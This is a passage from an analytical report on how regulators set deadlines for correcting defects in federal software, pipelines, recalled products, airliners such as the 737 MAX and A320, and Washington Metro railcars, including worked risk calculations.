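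Agencies had some practice before December. In late October, CISA gave them until Thursday, October 29, to deal with flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, the extent of successful attacks was still unclear two days before the deadline, so CISA evidently did not wait to learn how much damage the attackers had done.

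### Pipeline tiers based on measured damage

American pipeline rules have used tiers since the early 2000s, but an inspector's measurements take the place of most of the yes-or-no questions. Operators send an instrument through the pipe to look for dents, corrosion and cracks. For pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids that could affect high consequence areas, such as towns or drinking water sources, 49 CFR 195.452(h) assigns each kind of damage to a tier. The main conditions in the eCFR's *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas* are:

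| Tier | Dents | Other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | On top, deeper than 6% of the pipe's diameter; on top with any metal loss or cracking | More than 80% of the wall thickness lost; predicted burst pressure below the maximum operating pressure |
| 60 days | On top, deeper than 3%; on the bottom with any metal loss or cracking | None |
| 180 days | On top, deeper than 2%; on the bottom, deeper than 6% | General corrosion through more than 50% of the wall; confirmed cracks; gouges deeper than 12.5% of the wall |

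Dents on the top of a pipe have stricter limits, presumably because digging machines hit pipes from above and tend to scrape off metal as well. The immediate tier also includes anything that the operator's evaluator judges to need immediate action. CISA's table has no equivalent entry, although the directive tells agencies to correct flaws as quickly as possible and to treat its deadlines as the latest acceptable dates.

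For immediate conditions, the operator must reduce the pressure or shut the pipeline down until it finishes the repair. It normally calculates the safe pressure from the strength of the remaining metal. If no suitable method exists, it must reduce the pressure to at least 20% below the actual operating pressure in the two months before the inspection. A pipe that has been running at 1,000 pounds per square inch can hold that pressure, so at 800 it has a margin of 25% (1,000/800 = 1.25), at least until the damage grows. If a reduction lasts more than 365 days, the operator must explain the delay to the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), and take further action to keep the pipeline safe.

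The 60-day and 180-day deadlines run from "discovery", the point at which the operator has enough information to recognise the threat. The operator has up to 180 days after an inspection to reach that point, or longer if it can show that 180 days is impracticable. A dent in the 180-day tier could therefore stay in the pipe for almost a year after the inspection.

Gas pipelines have had a different set of tiers under 49 CFR 192.933, which requires operators in high consequence areas to respond to some conditions immediately, respond to others within a year, and only monitor a third group. In 2022 PHMSA rewrote the gas criteria to rely more on the pressure at which a damaged pipe would fail. In July 2026 it proposed the same change for hazardous liquid pipelines in *Pipeline safety repair criteria for hazardous liquid and gas transmission pipelines* (2026).

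PHMSA justifies the change by criticizing its own table. A dent or crack of a given depth may be harmless in a thick pipe at low pressure and dangerous in a thin one at high pressure, but the same depth limits apply to both. PHMSA also admits that the original response times were largely not based on how long the damaged pipe would remain safe. As a result, operators have dug up and repaired pipes that were in good condition.

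The proposal would sort metal loss and cracks by the ratio of predicted failure pressure to maximum operating pressure. A ratio of 1.1 or less would require an immediate response, and a higher ratio, up to 1.39, would require a response within a year. On a line with a maximum operating pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch, corrosion predicted to fail at 1,080 would fall in the immediate tier. The present rule puts corrosion on that line in the immediate tier only if the predicted burst pressure is below 1,000 or more than 80% of the wall has gone. The immediate tier would become stricter in this respect, but a single one-year tier would replace the 60-day and 180-day tiers.

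PHMSA expects savings of about $390 million a year. But smaller operators asked it to keep the depth limits as an option because the engineering analysis is expensive to set up, and the proposal keeps some of those limits alongside the ratios. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, warned against weakening protection, as did the association of state pipeline inspectors, which credits the existing rules with reducing the accident rate. A calculated failure pressure is a better guide to danger than depth, but a small company can apply a depth limit correctly with a table and a measurement.

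### Recall classes that set no date

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sorts defects into tiers, but the tiers don't set deadlines. Under 21 CFR part 7, a recall of a medicine, medical device or food is class I if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where the probability of serious harm is remote. Class III is for products that are unlikely to harm health. To assign a class, FDA scientists consider whether injuries have already happened, who is most at risk, and how severe and how likely the harm is.

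A recall's class helps determine how far down the supply chain it goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how thoroughly the company must check that customers received the notice. A company can start the recall before the FDA has classified it. Timing depends on each recall's plan, so two class I recalls may take very different lengths of time.

Severity alone does not determine how soon to correct a defect when the correction is itself dangerous, which is a good reason not to set one deadline for each class. A contaminated medicine should come off the shelf at once, but removing a defective heart implant requires surgery, which may be riskier for some patients than leaving the implant in and monitoring it. Software patches can also cause harm, and under directive 22-01 CISA would remove a flaw from the catalogue if the patch caused a worse problem than the flaw.

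### What a table gains and loses

Sorting flaws with a table is fast and treats like cases alike. Under the old system, Beardsley said, it was "always a little mysterious" why some listed flaws had deadlines of one day or seven. Now an agency can see the reason for a deadline and plan for it, and an auditor can check whether the agency applied the right one. Agencies also have a harder time arguing that their case is special.

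The disadvantage is that only the answers to the four questions can affect the deadline. A server that publishes a cafeteria menu and one that pays out benefits have the same deadline if their answers match. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust makes a related objection in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. He argues that, whatever its severity score, a flaw matters much less if an attacker can't use it to reach privileged accounts. The table does not take this into account.

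The directive also puts more urgency on the edge of a network than on its core, a gap CISA has acknowledged. *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the agency's defence that attackers inside a network mostly rely on stolen credentials and poor settings, which patches don't fix.

The boundaries between categories cause problems even when everyone agrees on the questions. Under CERT/CC's definitions, an attack with only a low random chance of giving total control counts as giving partial control. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who automates 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000). Yet for an exposed, unlisted flaw, rating the control "partial" instead of "total" extends the deadline from three days to 14.

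Even a simple limit on corrosion depth takes some judgement to apply, because instruments are imprecise. PHMSA reports that one common type of inspection tool measures corrosion depth to within 10% of the wall thickness, with 80% certainty. If the tool's errors follow a bell curve, a reading of 75% metal loss leaves roughly a one in four chance that the true loss is above 80%, the limit for immediate repair. The regulations require operators to consider this uncertainty.

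Wiley Rein points out that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard for an organisation to verify. One solution is to assume the worst. According to Automox, an agency must treat a system as exposed unless it can show otherwise, and FedRAMP requires cloud suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence against it. This gives agencies and suppliers a reason to find out the facts. But if too much remains unknown, the three-day tier fills up with flaws that don't belong there, and the same staff must divide their time between those and the urgent ones.

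Assuming the worst does not help with flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not listed, another omission that Wiley Rein criticises. CISA said under directive 22-01 that it updated the catalogue within 24 hours of learning of an attack, but it can't list a flaw if nobody has reported an attack. If an exposed flaw that gives total control through a manual attack is missing from the catalogue, the deadline is 14 days instead of three, and there is no check for a break-in.

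The table is weakest when no correction exists. Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch, and that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or other mitigation is available. Under directive 22-01, CISA listed a flaw only if there was a clear way to remedy it. If CISA still applies that condition, a flaw that attackers are using and nobody can fix could get a later deadline than a similar flaw with a patch.

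Under the older directive, an agency that could not correct a listed flaw in time had to take the affected system off its network, and CISA granted no waivers. The new guidance tells agencies to contact CISA if they have severe difficulty with a patch. The pipeline rules are clearer on this point, since an operator that finds an immediate condition must cut the pressure or shut the line down even if the replacement pipe is months away.

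## Calculating how long a defect may stay in service

Aviation regulators calculate how long a defective aircraft may keep flying, whereas CISA takes its deadlines from a table. The regulator sets a limit on the total risk a defect may add, and engineers estimate how much risk it adds per flight hour. Dividing the limit by the hourly risk gives the number of flight hours allowed before the defect must be corrected. Europe and the United States both use this method but set the limit differently. In both, the result depends heavily on the estimate of hourly risk, which was probably far too low for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018.

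### The European risk allowance

Every airworthiness directive from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, must state a compliance time. The company that designed the aircraft first has 72 hours to report a possible unsafe condition. Within 30 days it should send a risk assessment showing either that the aircraft can fly safely until the correction arrives or that it needs immediate measures. EASA must then judge whether the proposed correction will come soon enough. Its guidance, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), gives a method for doing this, which Britain's CAA also uses.

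Only grounding removes the risk at once, but EASA accepts that it also has a duty to keep air services running, so it tolerates some extra risk for a while. In its example, an aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would nearly double its lifetime average risk (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). EASA thinks this may be too much and suggests that all the defects in an aircraft's life should together add no more than about a third to the risk of the basic design.

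The allowance for a single defect follows in four steps:

1. A large airliner should have no more than one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours for reasons to do with the aircraft itself.
2. Over a life of 60,000 hours, this target gives a risk of 60,000/10,000,000 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.
3. The method reserves a quarter of that, 0.0015, for defects discovered in service. The other three quarters cover the basic design, which is why defects may add one third to it.
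4. An aircraft might have ten such defects in its life, so each gets a tenth of the reserve: 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000.

The number of flight hours a defect may stay in service is 0.00015 divided by the risk of catastrophe it adds per flight hour. A defect that adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour raises the risk to twice the target rate and may stay for 1,500 hours. If the added risk is 1 in a million per hour, the limit is 150 hours.

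Taken alone, this formula would allow a defect with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of destroying the aircraft to stay for an hour and a half, because so short an exposure hardly changes the risk over a lifetime. But passengers flying during that time would face 1,000 times the target risk. The method therefore also limits the risk to 2 in a million per hour, or 20 times the target. Above that limit, the aircraft should not carry passengers.

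If each of 2,000 aircraft uses up its allowance of 1.5 in 10,000, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet is 0.3, which means about a 26% chance of at least one. A second limit therefore caps the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the fleet during the correction period at 0.1. For 2,000 aircraft and a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, this reduces the time allowed from 1,500 hours to 0.1/(2,000 × 0.0000001) = 500 hours. The fleet limit is stricter than the limit per aircraft for fleets of 667 or more, because 667 × 0.00015 is just over 0.1.

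| Defect's risk of catastrophe per flight hour | Time available, fleets up to 666 aircraft | Time available, fleet of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 500 hours |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 hours | 100 hours |
| 1 in a million | 150 hours | 50 hours |
| 2 in a million | 75 hours | 25 hours |
| More than 2 in a million | None | None |

An airliner that flies eight hours a day takes about six months to fly 1,500 hours and about three days to fly 25. These times are averages over the affected aircraft. If airlines correct their aircraft at a steady pace, the average aircraft waits half as long as the last one, so an average of 1,500 hours allows a deadline of 3,000.

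EASA admits that the amount and duration of extra risk used to be "a matter of some arbitrary judgement". The method makes that judgement consistent, but the inputs still depend partly on judgement. If an aircraft had 20 defects in its life instead of ten, the calculation for each defect would stay the same, but the total extra risk would be twice the reserve. A design life of 90,000 hours would raise the allowance to 2.25 in 10,000, so airlines would have longer to correct each defect only because the aircraft was going to fly for more years.

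EASA considers it useful to compare the cost of correcting a defect with the cost of a crash multiplied by the probability of a crash, but it does not consider this comparison a justification for letting the risk significantly exceed the safety target in the long term.

### The American calculation

American engineers count expected deaths across the whole fleet. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (Order 8110.107B, 2023) describes the procedure. A draft of the agency's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, written to replace the 2011 edition, gives the formulas for airliners.

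An engineer, or preferably a group, first decides whether a reported problem needs urgent action. If it does, the FAA can start an emergency directive or an immediately adopted rule and finish the risk analysis later. Otherwise, an engineer estimates how many deaths to expect over the fleet's remaining life if the FAA does not order a correction, and the risk to a single person per flight hour. The Corrective Action Review Board meets if the risk reaches two thirds of the level at which the FAA would normally order a correction. This margin lets the board consider cases where a slightly different estimate would have reached that level.

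For a part that fails at a constant rate, the expected number of deaths is the product of seven quantities. The table lists them with values for a hypothetical defect.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Failures per flight hour | 1 in a million |
| U | Flight hours per airplane per day | 8 |
| Σ | Number of airplanes | 1,000 |
| T | Number of days | 90 |
| CP | Chance that a failure leads to an accident | 1 in 100 |
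| FIR | Share of the people on board who die in such an accident | 50% |
| EO | People on board | 180 |

The first four give 0.72 failures in 90 days. Multiplying by CP gives 0.0072 accidents, and multiplying by the 90 people who would die in each gives about 0.65 deaths. For an American design, the FAA normally counts every affected airplane in the world, including those yet to be built if the maker does not plan to change the design. The FAA takes FIR from the record of past accidents of the same kind, including those that everyone survived.

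The limit during the correction period is three expected deaths, which the imaginary defect reaches after 417 days (90 × 3/0.648). The period starts when the board decides that a correction is necessary, and it must cover designing the repair, writing the directive, making the parts, and the average time airlines take to install them. If the first three take 200 days, the average airplane can wait another 217, so airlines working at a steady pace could have about 434 days to repair all the airplanes. The FAA treats this figure as a planning aid, and the board judges a proposed correction by the number of deaths expected before it is in place.

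A limit of three expected deaths would be lenient for small airplanes. With 50 people on board, it would allow a 6% chance of a crash with no survivors, compared with 1.7% for an airplane carrying 180. For airplanes with fewer than 150 people, the FAA therefore uses a limit of 0.02 "weighted events". An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one weighted event, and one that kills half counts as 0.5. With 50 people on board, 0.02 weighted events equals one expected death. The two limits are equal at 150 people, because 0.02 × 150 = 3.

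The FAA also needs to decide which defects its engineers should work on first. It takes the deaths expected in the next 90 days, R90, and calculates:

Priority rating = 2 × log₁₀(R90/(2.552 × 10⁻¹⁰))

A parallel formula uses weighted events, and the higher of the two results is the rating. The imaginary defect has a rating of 18.8, while a defect with three expected deaths in 90 days has a rating of 20.1. A tenfold increase in expected deaths adds only two points, so the second defect is more than four times as dangerous as the first.

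For large fleets, the American limit is much tighter than the European one. Suppose the 2,000 aircraft in the earlier example, whose defect causes one catastrophe per 10 million hours, carry 180 people each and nobody survives a catastrophe. Under the European method, each aircraft may fly for 500 hours, or about two months. The fleet reaches the American limit of three expected deaths after 83 hours per aircraft, or about ten days. The FAA could not complete an ordinary rule in that time and would have to use one of its faster routes.

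For airplanes of this size, the comparison reverses below about 110 aircraft. A fleet of 20 would take more than 8,000 hours to reach three expected deaths. The FAA therefore also looks at the risk per flight hour, which can be unacceptable even when the fleet is too small for its total risk to be large. When only some aircraft have a defect, the FAA's engineers should include only those aircraft in the calculation. If the bad part is on 100 airplanes out of 1,000, averaging over the whole fleet would make the risk to passengers on those 100 look ten times smaller than it is.

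### Hidden failures, design errors and wear

The basic formula assumes that somebody notices a failure at the end of the flight. A dead warning switch stays dead until the next test, so the draft handbook replaces F with an effective frequency:

F × (1 + half the longest possible delay before detection/length of an average flight)

For two-hour flights and a test every 6,000 hours, the multiplier is 1 + 3,000/2 = 1,501. Testing every 2,000 hours reduces it to 501. If engineers are studying the failure of a single switch, ordering the more frequent tests therefore triples the time available for a permanent correction.

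Design errors need different treatment because they are present on every flight. Their own frequency, one per flight, is of little use as F, so the FAA's engineers use the frequency of a later event in the chain, such as the failure of a sensor on which badly designed software relies. CP then includes the chance that the crew cannot recover from what the software does next.

Wear is harder to handle, since the failure rate rises with age. Engineers usually describe it with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β). The parameter η is the age by which about 63% have failed. The failure rate is constant if β is 1, falls with age if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

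According to *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, the European guidance covers only constant failure rates. The paper proposes a Weibull version. Its example is a piece of engine equipment with a β of 2.9 and an η of 470 flight hours. With these values, 1.1% of the parts fail in the first 100 hours and 8% in the first 200. An engineer who assumed a constant rate after seeing the first 100 hours would expect only 2.2% to fail by 200 hours, and would set a deadline much too late. The paper also applies a limit of 7.5 in 100,000, half the usual allowance.

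Cracks create an additional difficulty because nobody knows which of the airplanes that mechanics have not inspected are already cracked. The draft handbook gets around this by defining failure as a crack long enough to cause an accident, since an accident would not have gone unnoticed. Engineers then treat each airplane in one of three ways:

- If mechanics found a crack, they add the time it would have needed to grow to accident size to the airplane's age, and count the airplane as a failure at that age.
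- If mechanics inspected the airplane and found nothing, they add the time in which a barely detectable crack would reach accident size, and count the airplane as having survived to that age.
- If nobody has inspected it, they count it as having survived to its present age.

A fleet may need an inspection deadline even if nobody has found a crack in it. *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a directive for 471 airplanes with no known cracks. Cracks had been found in metal reinforcements around openings on older 737s, and the FAA considered the MAX susceptible because Boeing designs and builds it in a similar way. The lack of known cracks in the MAX was weak evidence against this, since many of the older jets presumably had none at the same age. Boeing issued inspection instructions for the older model in 2019 and the FAA made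 them compulsory in 2021, but the order for the MAX did not take effect until September 10, 2026. A long delay is easier to defend for slow wear than for a sudden failure, provided there is a good estimate of how fast the cracks grow.

### The 737 MAX assessment of December 2018

A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. In November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it did not change the software.

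In December 2018 the FAA's engineers estimated that if nobody fixed the software, the fleet would have 15.4 crashes over its life, killing 2,921 people. The FAA nevertheless let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second airplane crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

The estimate of 2,921 deaths over the fleet's lifetime was relevant to whether to order a correction, and there was no real doubt that one was needed. Whether to ground the fleet in the meantime depended on how many deaths to expect before the correction was in place. That number could be small even though the lifetime total was enormous, because Boeing had not yet built most of the airplanes that would make up the fleet and expected to change the software long before they wore out. The decision to let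 the airplane keep flying was therefore not absurd on the method's own terms, though it is hard to understand in hindsight.

The FAA's estimate is much harder to defend. At 190 deaths per crash, a limit of three expected deaths corresponds to a 1 in 63 chance of another crash before the correction. If the FAA's estimate was within this limit, either the second crash was very bad luck or the true risk was much higher than estimated. A higher true risk is far more plausible, especially because the same software was involved in both crashes.

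The estimate of how pilots would respond was probably the weakest part of the calculation. For a design error of this kind, F would be the rate at which the sensor fails, which airlines have records of. CP would include the chance that a crew, surprised by several alarms at once, fails to work out what is happening and respond in time. Nobody had good data on this chance, and the new instructions in the manual made it tempting to assume it was now low.

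The draft handbook includes a check that might have raised doubts. Engineers multiply F and CP by the flying the fleet has already done, then compare the predicted number of accidents with the actual number, which was one by December 2018. Any assumptions that predicted a tiny fraction of a crash by then deserved suspicion, although a single crash isn't conclusive, since it is compatible at 95% confidence with an expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6.

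### What the National Academies criticised

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance on these decisions covered only a single best estimate of the risk. Engineers sometimes changed one input to see how the estimate changed, but they did not calculate how uncertain it was when several inputs could be wrong together.

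The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, recommended comparing the whole plausible range with the limit. If the range lies entirely on one side, the decision is clear. If it straddles the limit, even with the best estimate on the safe side, the FAA should collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backup systems and safety margins.

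Uncertainty can also change the expected number of deaths. Suppose engineers expect three deaths before a correction is complete, but see a 10% chance that the true risk is 30 times higher. The expected number is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 90 = 11.7, nearly four times the limit. A board that saw only the best estimate of three deaths would conclude that the airplanes could keep flying.

Another criticism concerned how the FAA judged a defect's urgency. Under the manual of the FAA's Seattle office, which handled Boeing airplanes in production, the board was to consider more than the calculated risk when deciding whether a defect was unsafe. It could, for example, take into account that a single failure might cause a catastrophe. But once the board had found a defect unsafe, the urgency depended only on the 90-day risk and the time left before the limit. The National Academies found no guidance on considering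 the other factors at this stage, which seems to be where they would have mattered most for the MAX. There was also no guidance on adding up the risks from several defects on the same type of airplane.

The FAA also had no documented process for independent review. The estimates often cannot be checked against experience because the airplane is new or the failure is rare, so the National Academies considered outside review more important. They pointed to the NRC, which lets a nuclear plant's owner present new information before a final enforcement decision. The NRC also assesses its own oversight programme every year and has had several outside bodies evaluate it. The National Academies recommended that the FAA study whether independent experts could review significant cases.

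### What the FAA changed

The FAA's 2023 order and a later amendment respond in part to the review and to a law Congress passed in December 2020. Engineers must now give the staff who certify new designs data on how pilots respond to failures, so that those staff can correct assumptions that proved wrong. If a fatal airliner accident is likely to lead to a directive on the design, the FAA must tell Congress what its risk assessment found. An estimate like the one from December 2018 would therefore reach people outside the agency much sooner.

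The changes on uncertainty are weaker. The amended order says engineers "should" test how the result varies with the inputs if uncertainty is high, particularly if the possible harm is severe or the risk is above two thirds of the limit. This is only advice, because under the order's rules only "must" creates a requirement.

The draft handbook recommends high and low estimates for uncertain inputs, including those that depend on human reliability. It also advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs rather than set them all to their worst values at once. This avoids absurdly pessimistic results but leaves the FAA close to the practice that the National Academies had criticised. It would be better to give each input a probability distribution and calculate the resulting range, which would include the bad combinations without treating them as certain.

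The FAA insists on best estimates because its resources are limited. If engineers inflate some risks to be cautious, those defects will take staff away from more dangerous ones. This is a good argument when the estimates are used only to rank defects. It is weaker when they are used to set deadlines, because a single underestimate can leave passengers exposed for too long. EASA, by contrast, advises assessing the rates of hidden failures conservatively.

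The difference is largest when there have been no failures. In that case, the draft handbook suggests estimating the failure rate as 0.693 divided by the fleet's total flight hours, the rate at which the fleet would have had a 50% chance of no failures. The 3/n rule for clean tests gives a 95% upper confidence limit more than four times as high. If the true rate were that high, the defect would use up its risk allowance in less than a quarter of the calculated time.

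### Airlines that wanted more time

The wing-like horizontal stabiliser on an airliner's tail pivots on two hinges, and a long screw tilts it to keep the nose at the right angle. Wear in these parts allows slight unintended movement of the stabiliser, called free play. In January 2026 the FAA proposed a directive after several airlines reported that 737s had pitched up and down in flight. The FAA warned that too much free play could lead to flutter, a violent vibration that might make the airplane uncontrollable.

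The final directive, issued on October 19, 2026, applied to 1,987 US-registered airplanes of the generation before the MAX. According to UA.News' *FAA orders inspections of nearly 2,000 Boeing 737 aircraft* (2026), airlines have 12 months to make the first measurement of the free play. Each measurement takes about six hours of work and costs $510, so measuring the US fleet once costs about $1 million, not counting repairs.

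Canadian North asked for 36 months so it could combine the measurement with major maintenance. United Airlines wanted longer intervals between repeat measurements on airplanes with new hinge bearings. Alaska Airlines asked to repair worn parts without the checks in between, according to El Cronista's *Casi 2,000 Boeing 737 deberán pasar por una inspección* (2026). The FAA refused all three requests but let airlines do the intermediate check early and finish the repairs in the same maintenance visit.

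The FAA's main reason was that airlines need to monitor free play whether the parts are original, repaired or new. This is a direct response to United and Alaska, since new bearings also wear. It does less to explain why the first measurement could not wait for three years. The $510 probably excludes the main cost to Canadian North, which is taking an airplane out of service when it would otherwise be flying.

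The three-death limit left the FAA little room. More than 5,160 of these airplanes are in service worldwide. If each flies eight hours a day, the fleet flies about 15 million hours a year. If a crash would kill 180 people, three expected deaths correspond to one sixtieth of a crash, so a one-year delay stays within the limit only if the defect causes less than one crash per 900 million flight hours. A three-year delay would require less than one per 2.7 billion. Wear further increases the risk of a longer delay. If β is 3, a part that is already ten years old is about 3.6 times as likely to fail in the next three years as in the next one.

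The FAA did not disclose how many incidents there had been or when they happened, so outsiders cannot repeat its calculation. They also cannot tell whether 12 months was the longest safe time or a convenient round number. The period of exposure was longer than the 12-month deadline, because Boeing had issued its inspection instructions on June 12, 2025, and the directive did not take effect until November 23, 2026. If the 12 months run from the effective date, some airplanes may have their first measurement almost two and a half years after Boeing's instructions.

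An airline can still apply for its own extension if it shows that its airplanes will remain acceptably safe. If an airline with 20 airplanes took three years instead of one, the expected deaths across a fleet of more than 5,000 would hardly change. But its passengers would fly on airplanes whose wear nobody had measured, and other airlines could ask for the same extension. Measurements showing little free play and slow wear in a sample of the airline's own airplanes would be a much stronger argument than the convenience of its maintenance schedule.

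## Restricting use until the correction is made

The European and American methods both divide a fixed limit on risk by the risk per hour, so lowering the hourly risk extends the time allowed for the correction. An interim restriction that removes 80% of the risk makes that time five times as long, and one that removes 95% makes it 20 times as long. But those figures hold only if everyone complies. If pilots carry out an emergency instruction correctly only 60% of the time, an instruction that would otherwise remove 95% of the risk removes 57%, and the time allowed is only 2.3 times as long.

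The table lists the main options from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | How it lowers the risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or instruction to operators | People avoid the dangerous situation or respond to it better | Somebody has to do the right thing, often under pressure |
| Repeated inspection | Mechanics find the defect before it becomes dangerous | The defect may grow too fast between inspections |
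| Limit on conditions of use | The system runs with more margin, like a damaged pipeline at reduced pressure | Engineers may not know which conditions matter |
| Return to an earlier version | The change that introduced the defect disappears | So do the improvements that came with it |
| Withdrawal from service | Nobody is exposed | People lose the service and turn to substitutes |

A mild restriction can still be urgent. In June 2026 EASA issued an emergency directive for 16 Airbus A380s, but it called for wing spar inspections, with repairs only if necessary, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus A380 Wing Spars Should be Inspected Urgently, EASA Says*.

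### The return to older software on the Airbus A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the official record republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

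The airplane's elevator aileron computers control its pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, published by France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), cites preliminary information from the American authorities that the upset probably happened as control switched between two of these computers. JetBlue identified one as faulty and replaced it, and the airplane passed its test, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Replacing the computer would have been enough if the problem had been confined to that unit.

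But Airbus found a weakness in the design. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), reported that solar flares could disrupt one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the airplane's structure.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. Airliners mostly guard against this by having several channels do the same calculation and outvote a wrong answer. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of critical data. Daniels suspects that the new software, L104, made the computer vulnerable by introducing a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little protection of its own. This is a guess, since Airbus had released no further details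 and the American investigation was still open in May 2026.

Airbus sent its alert on Friday, November 28, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when the alert went out, according to CTV News. Airlines had to return affected airplanes to the previous software version, L103+, before their next flight, but the directives allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Airplanes with other computers or earlier software could keep flying, but airlines could not convert them to the affected configuration.

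On most airplanes, a mechanic plugged a portable data loader into the cockpit, installed the old software on one computer, confirmed its part number, and did the same on the other. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for this work. Some older jets needed replacement computers, which took longer. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected airplanes still needed modification by December 1.

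The work went quickly partly because several airlines found that fewer of their jets were affected than they had first thought. The alert did not give serial numbers, and Airbus did not have full real-time knowledge of which software each airplane was running, according to industry sources in Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). At least one large airline was delayed because it had too few data loaders. The Colombian airline Avianca initially said more than 70% of its fleet was affected, and it stopped selling tickets for travel before December 8.

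In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 airplanes but estimated that only about 550 might need the work. Labour for those 550 would cost about $140,000, or $255 per airplane, not counting parts or cancelled flights.

The order was probably stricter than a calculation from the average risk would have required. If 6,000 airplanes each flew eight hours a day, they flew about 1.4 million hours in total between the upset and the alert, and Airbus described only one upset. Even if the defect caused a catastrophe every 10 million hours, the European method would allow about three weeks to correct a fleet of this size. But the average is a poor guide because a strong solar flare could affect many airplanes within a few hours, so a month without an upset would be weak evidence that the next month would be safe. The remedy was also cheap,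 so the regulators had little reason to wait for a better estimate.

Returning to an earlier version carries some risk. Airbus links L104 to a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so the older software, L103+, may lack some protection that the update was meant to add. But airlines had already flown with L103+, so its faults were more likely to have been found.

### Loose wheels on the Washington Metro

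Washington's Metro had no earlier version to return to. The wheels on its 7000-series railcars were pressed onto slightly oversized axles, and only friction held them in place. On October 12, 2021, one car derailed three times. It returned to the track the first two times without staff noticing, but the third derailment stranded a train with 187 passengers in a tunnel. Nobody was seriously hurt. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the wheels on one axle had crept outward until they were about two inches too far apart (*Derailment of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train Near Rosslyn Station*, 2023).

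Mechanics measured the wheels every 90 days, and this car had passed 75 days earlier. If that measurement was right, the gap grew by an average of more than a fortieth of an inch per day, although some of the movement may have happened during the derailments. At that average rate, a pair of wheels could cross the entire permitted range, an eighth of an inch, in five days, so a 90-day interval offered little protection.

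Metro's railcar department had found 31 sets of wheels outside the limits since 2017, including 18 in 2021. It replaced them but did not analyse the trend, and the NTSB found that nobody outside the department knew of the problem.

On October 17, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the system, ordered Metro to withdraw all 748 cars by 5 a.m. the next day. WMSC's *Order of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission* (2021) states that nobody knew how common the defect was or had determined how often to inspect for it, which ruled out a milder restriction. The withdrawal removed nearly 60% of the fleet from service and left most lines with a train about every 30 minutes, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA ordered to remove 7000-series fleet following Blue Line derailment*.

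In December, WMSC accepted a plan to return up to 336 cars gradually, with an inspection every seven days (Luczak, *WMATA 7000-Series Cars Sidelined, Again*). Metro soon paused returning more cars and switched to daily inspections (METRO Magazine, *D.C. Metro Pauses 7000-Series Railcar Ramp Up*, 2021). WMSC then found that at least five of the 40 cars already back in service did not meet the plan's criteria (Greater Greater Washington, *Unapproved process change grounds Metro’s 7000-series railcars (again)*).

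Measuring more often does not help if a car that fails can still carry passengers. WMSC's second order, on December 29, therefore dealt mainly with Metro's procedures. Metro had to show how it would keep failed cars out of service and stop staff from using unofficial methods. It also had to reconsider the inspection interval using all the latest data, and give WMSC 14 days to review any later change to the plan.

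| Date | 7000-series cars in service | Wheel measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the derailment | All 748 | Every 90 days |
| October 18, 2021 | None | Investigation only |
| December 2021 | About 40, with up to 336 planned | Every 7 days, then daily |
| From December 29, 2021 | None | Investigation only |
| Mid-2022 | Eight trains at first | Daily |
| Early January 2023 | A larger but limited number | Every 4 days |
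| From January 20, 2023 | More trains | Every 7 days |
| January 2024 | Full service restored | Every 30 days for the original types of wheel assembly |

Metro had to support each longer interval with data. WMSC first refused the change from four days to seven, and Metro asked for mediation. According to Trains, WMSC agreed after reviewing Metro's measurements further. WMSC also rejected plans that relied on equipment whose safety certification Metro had not finished.
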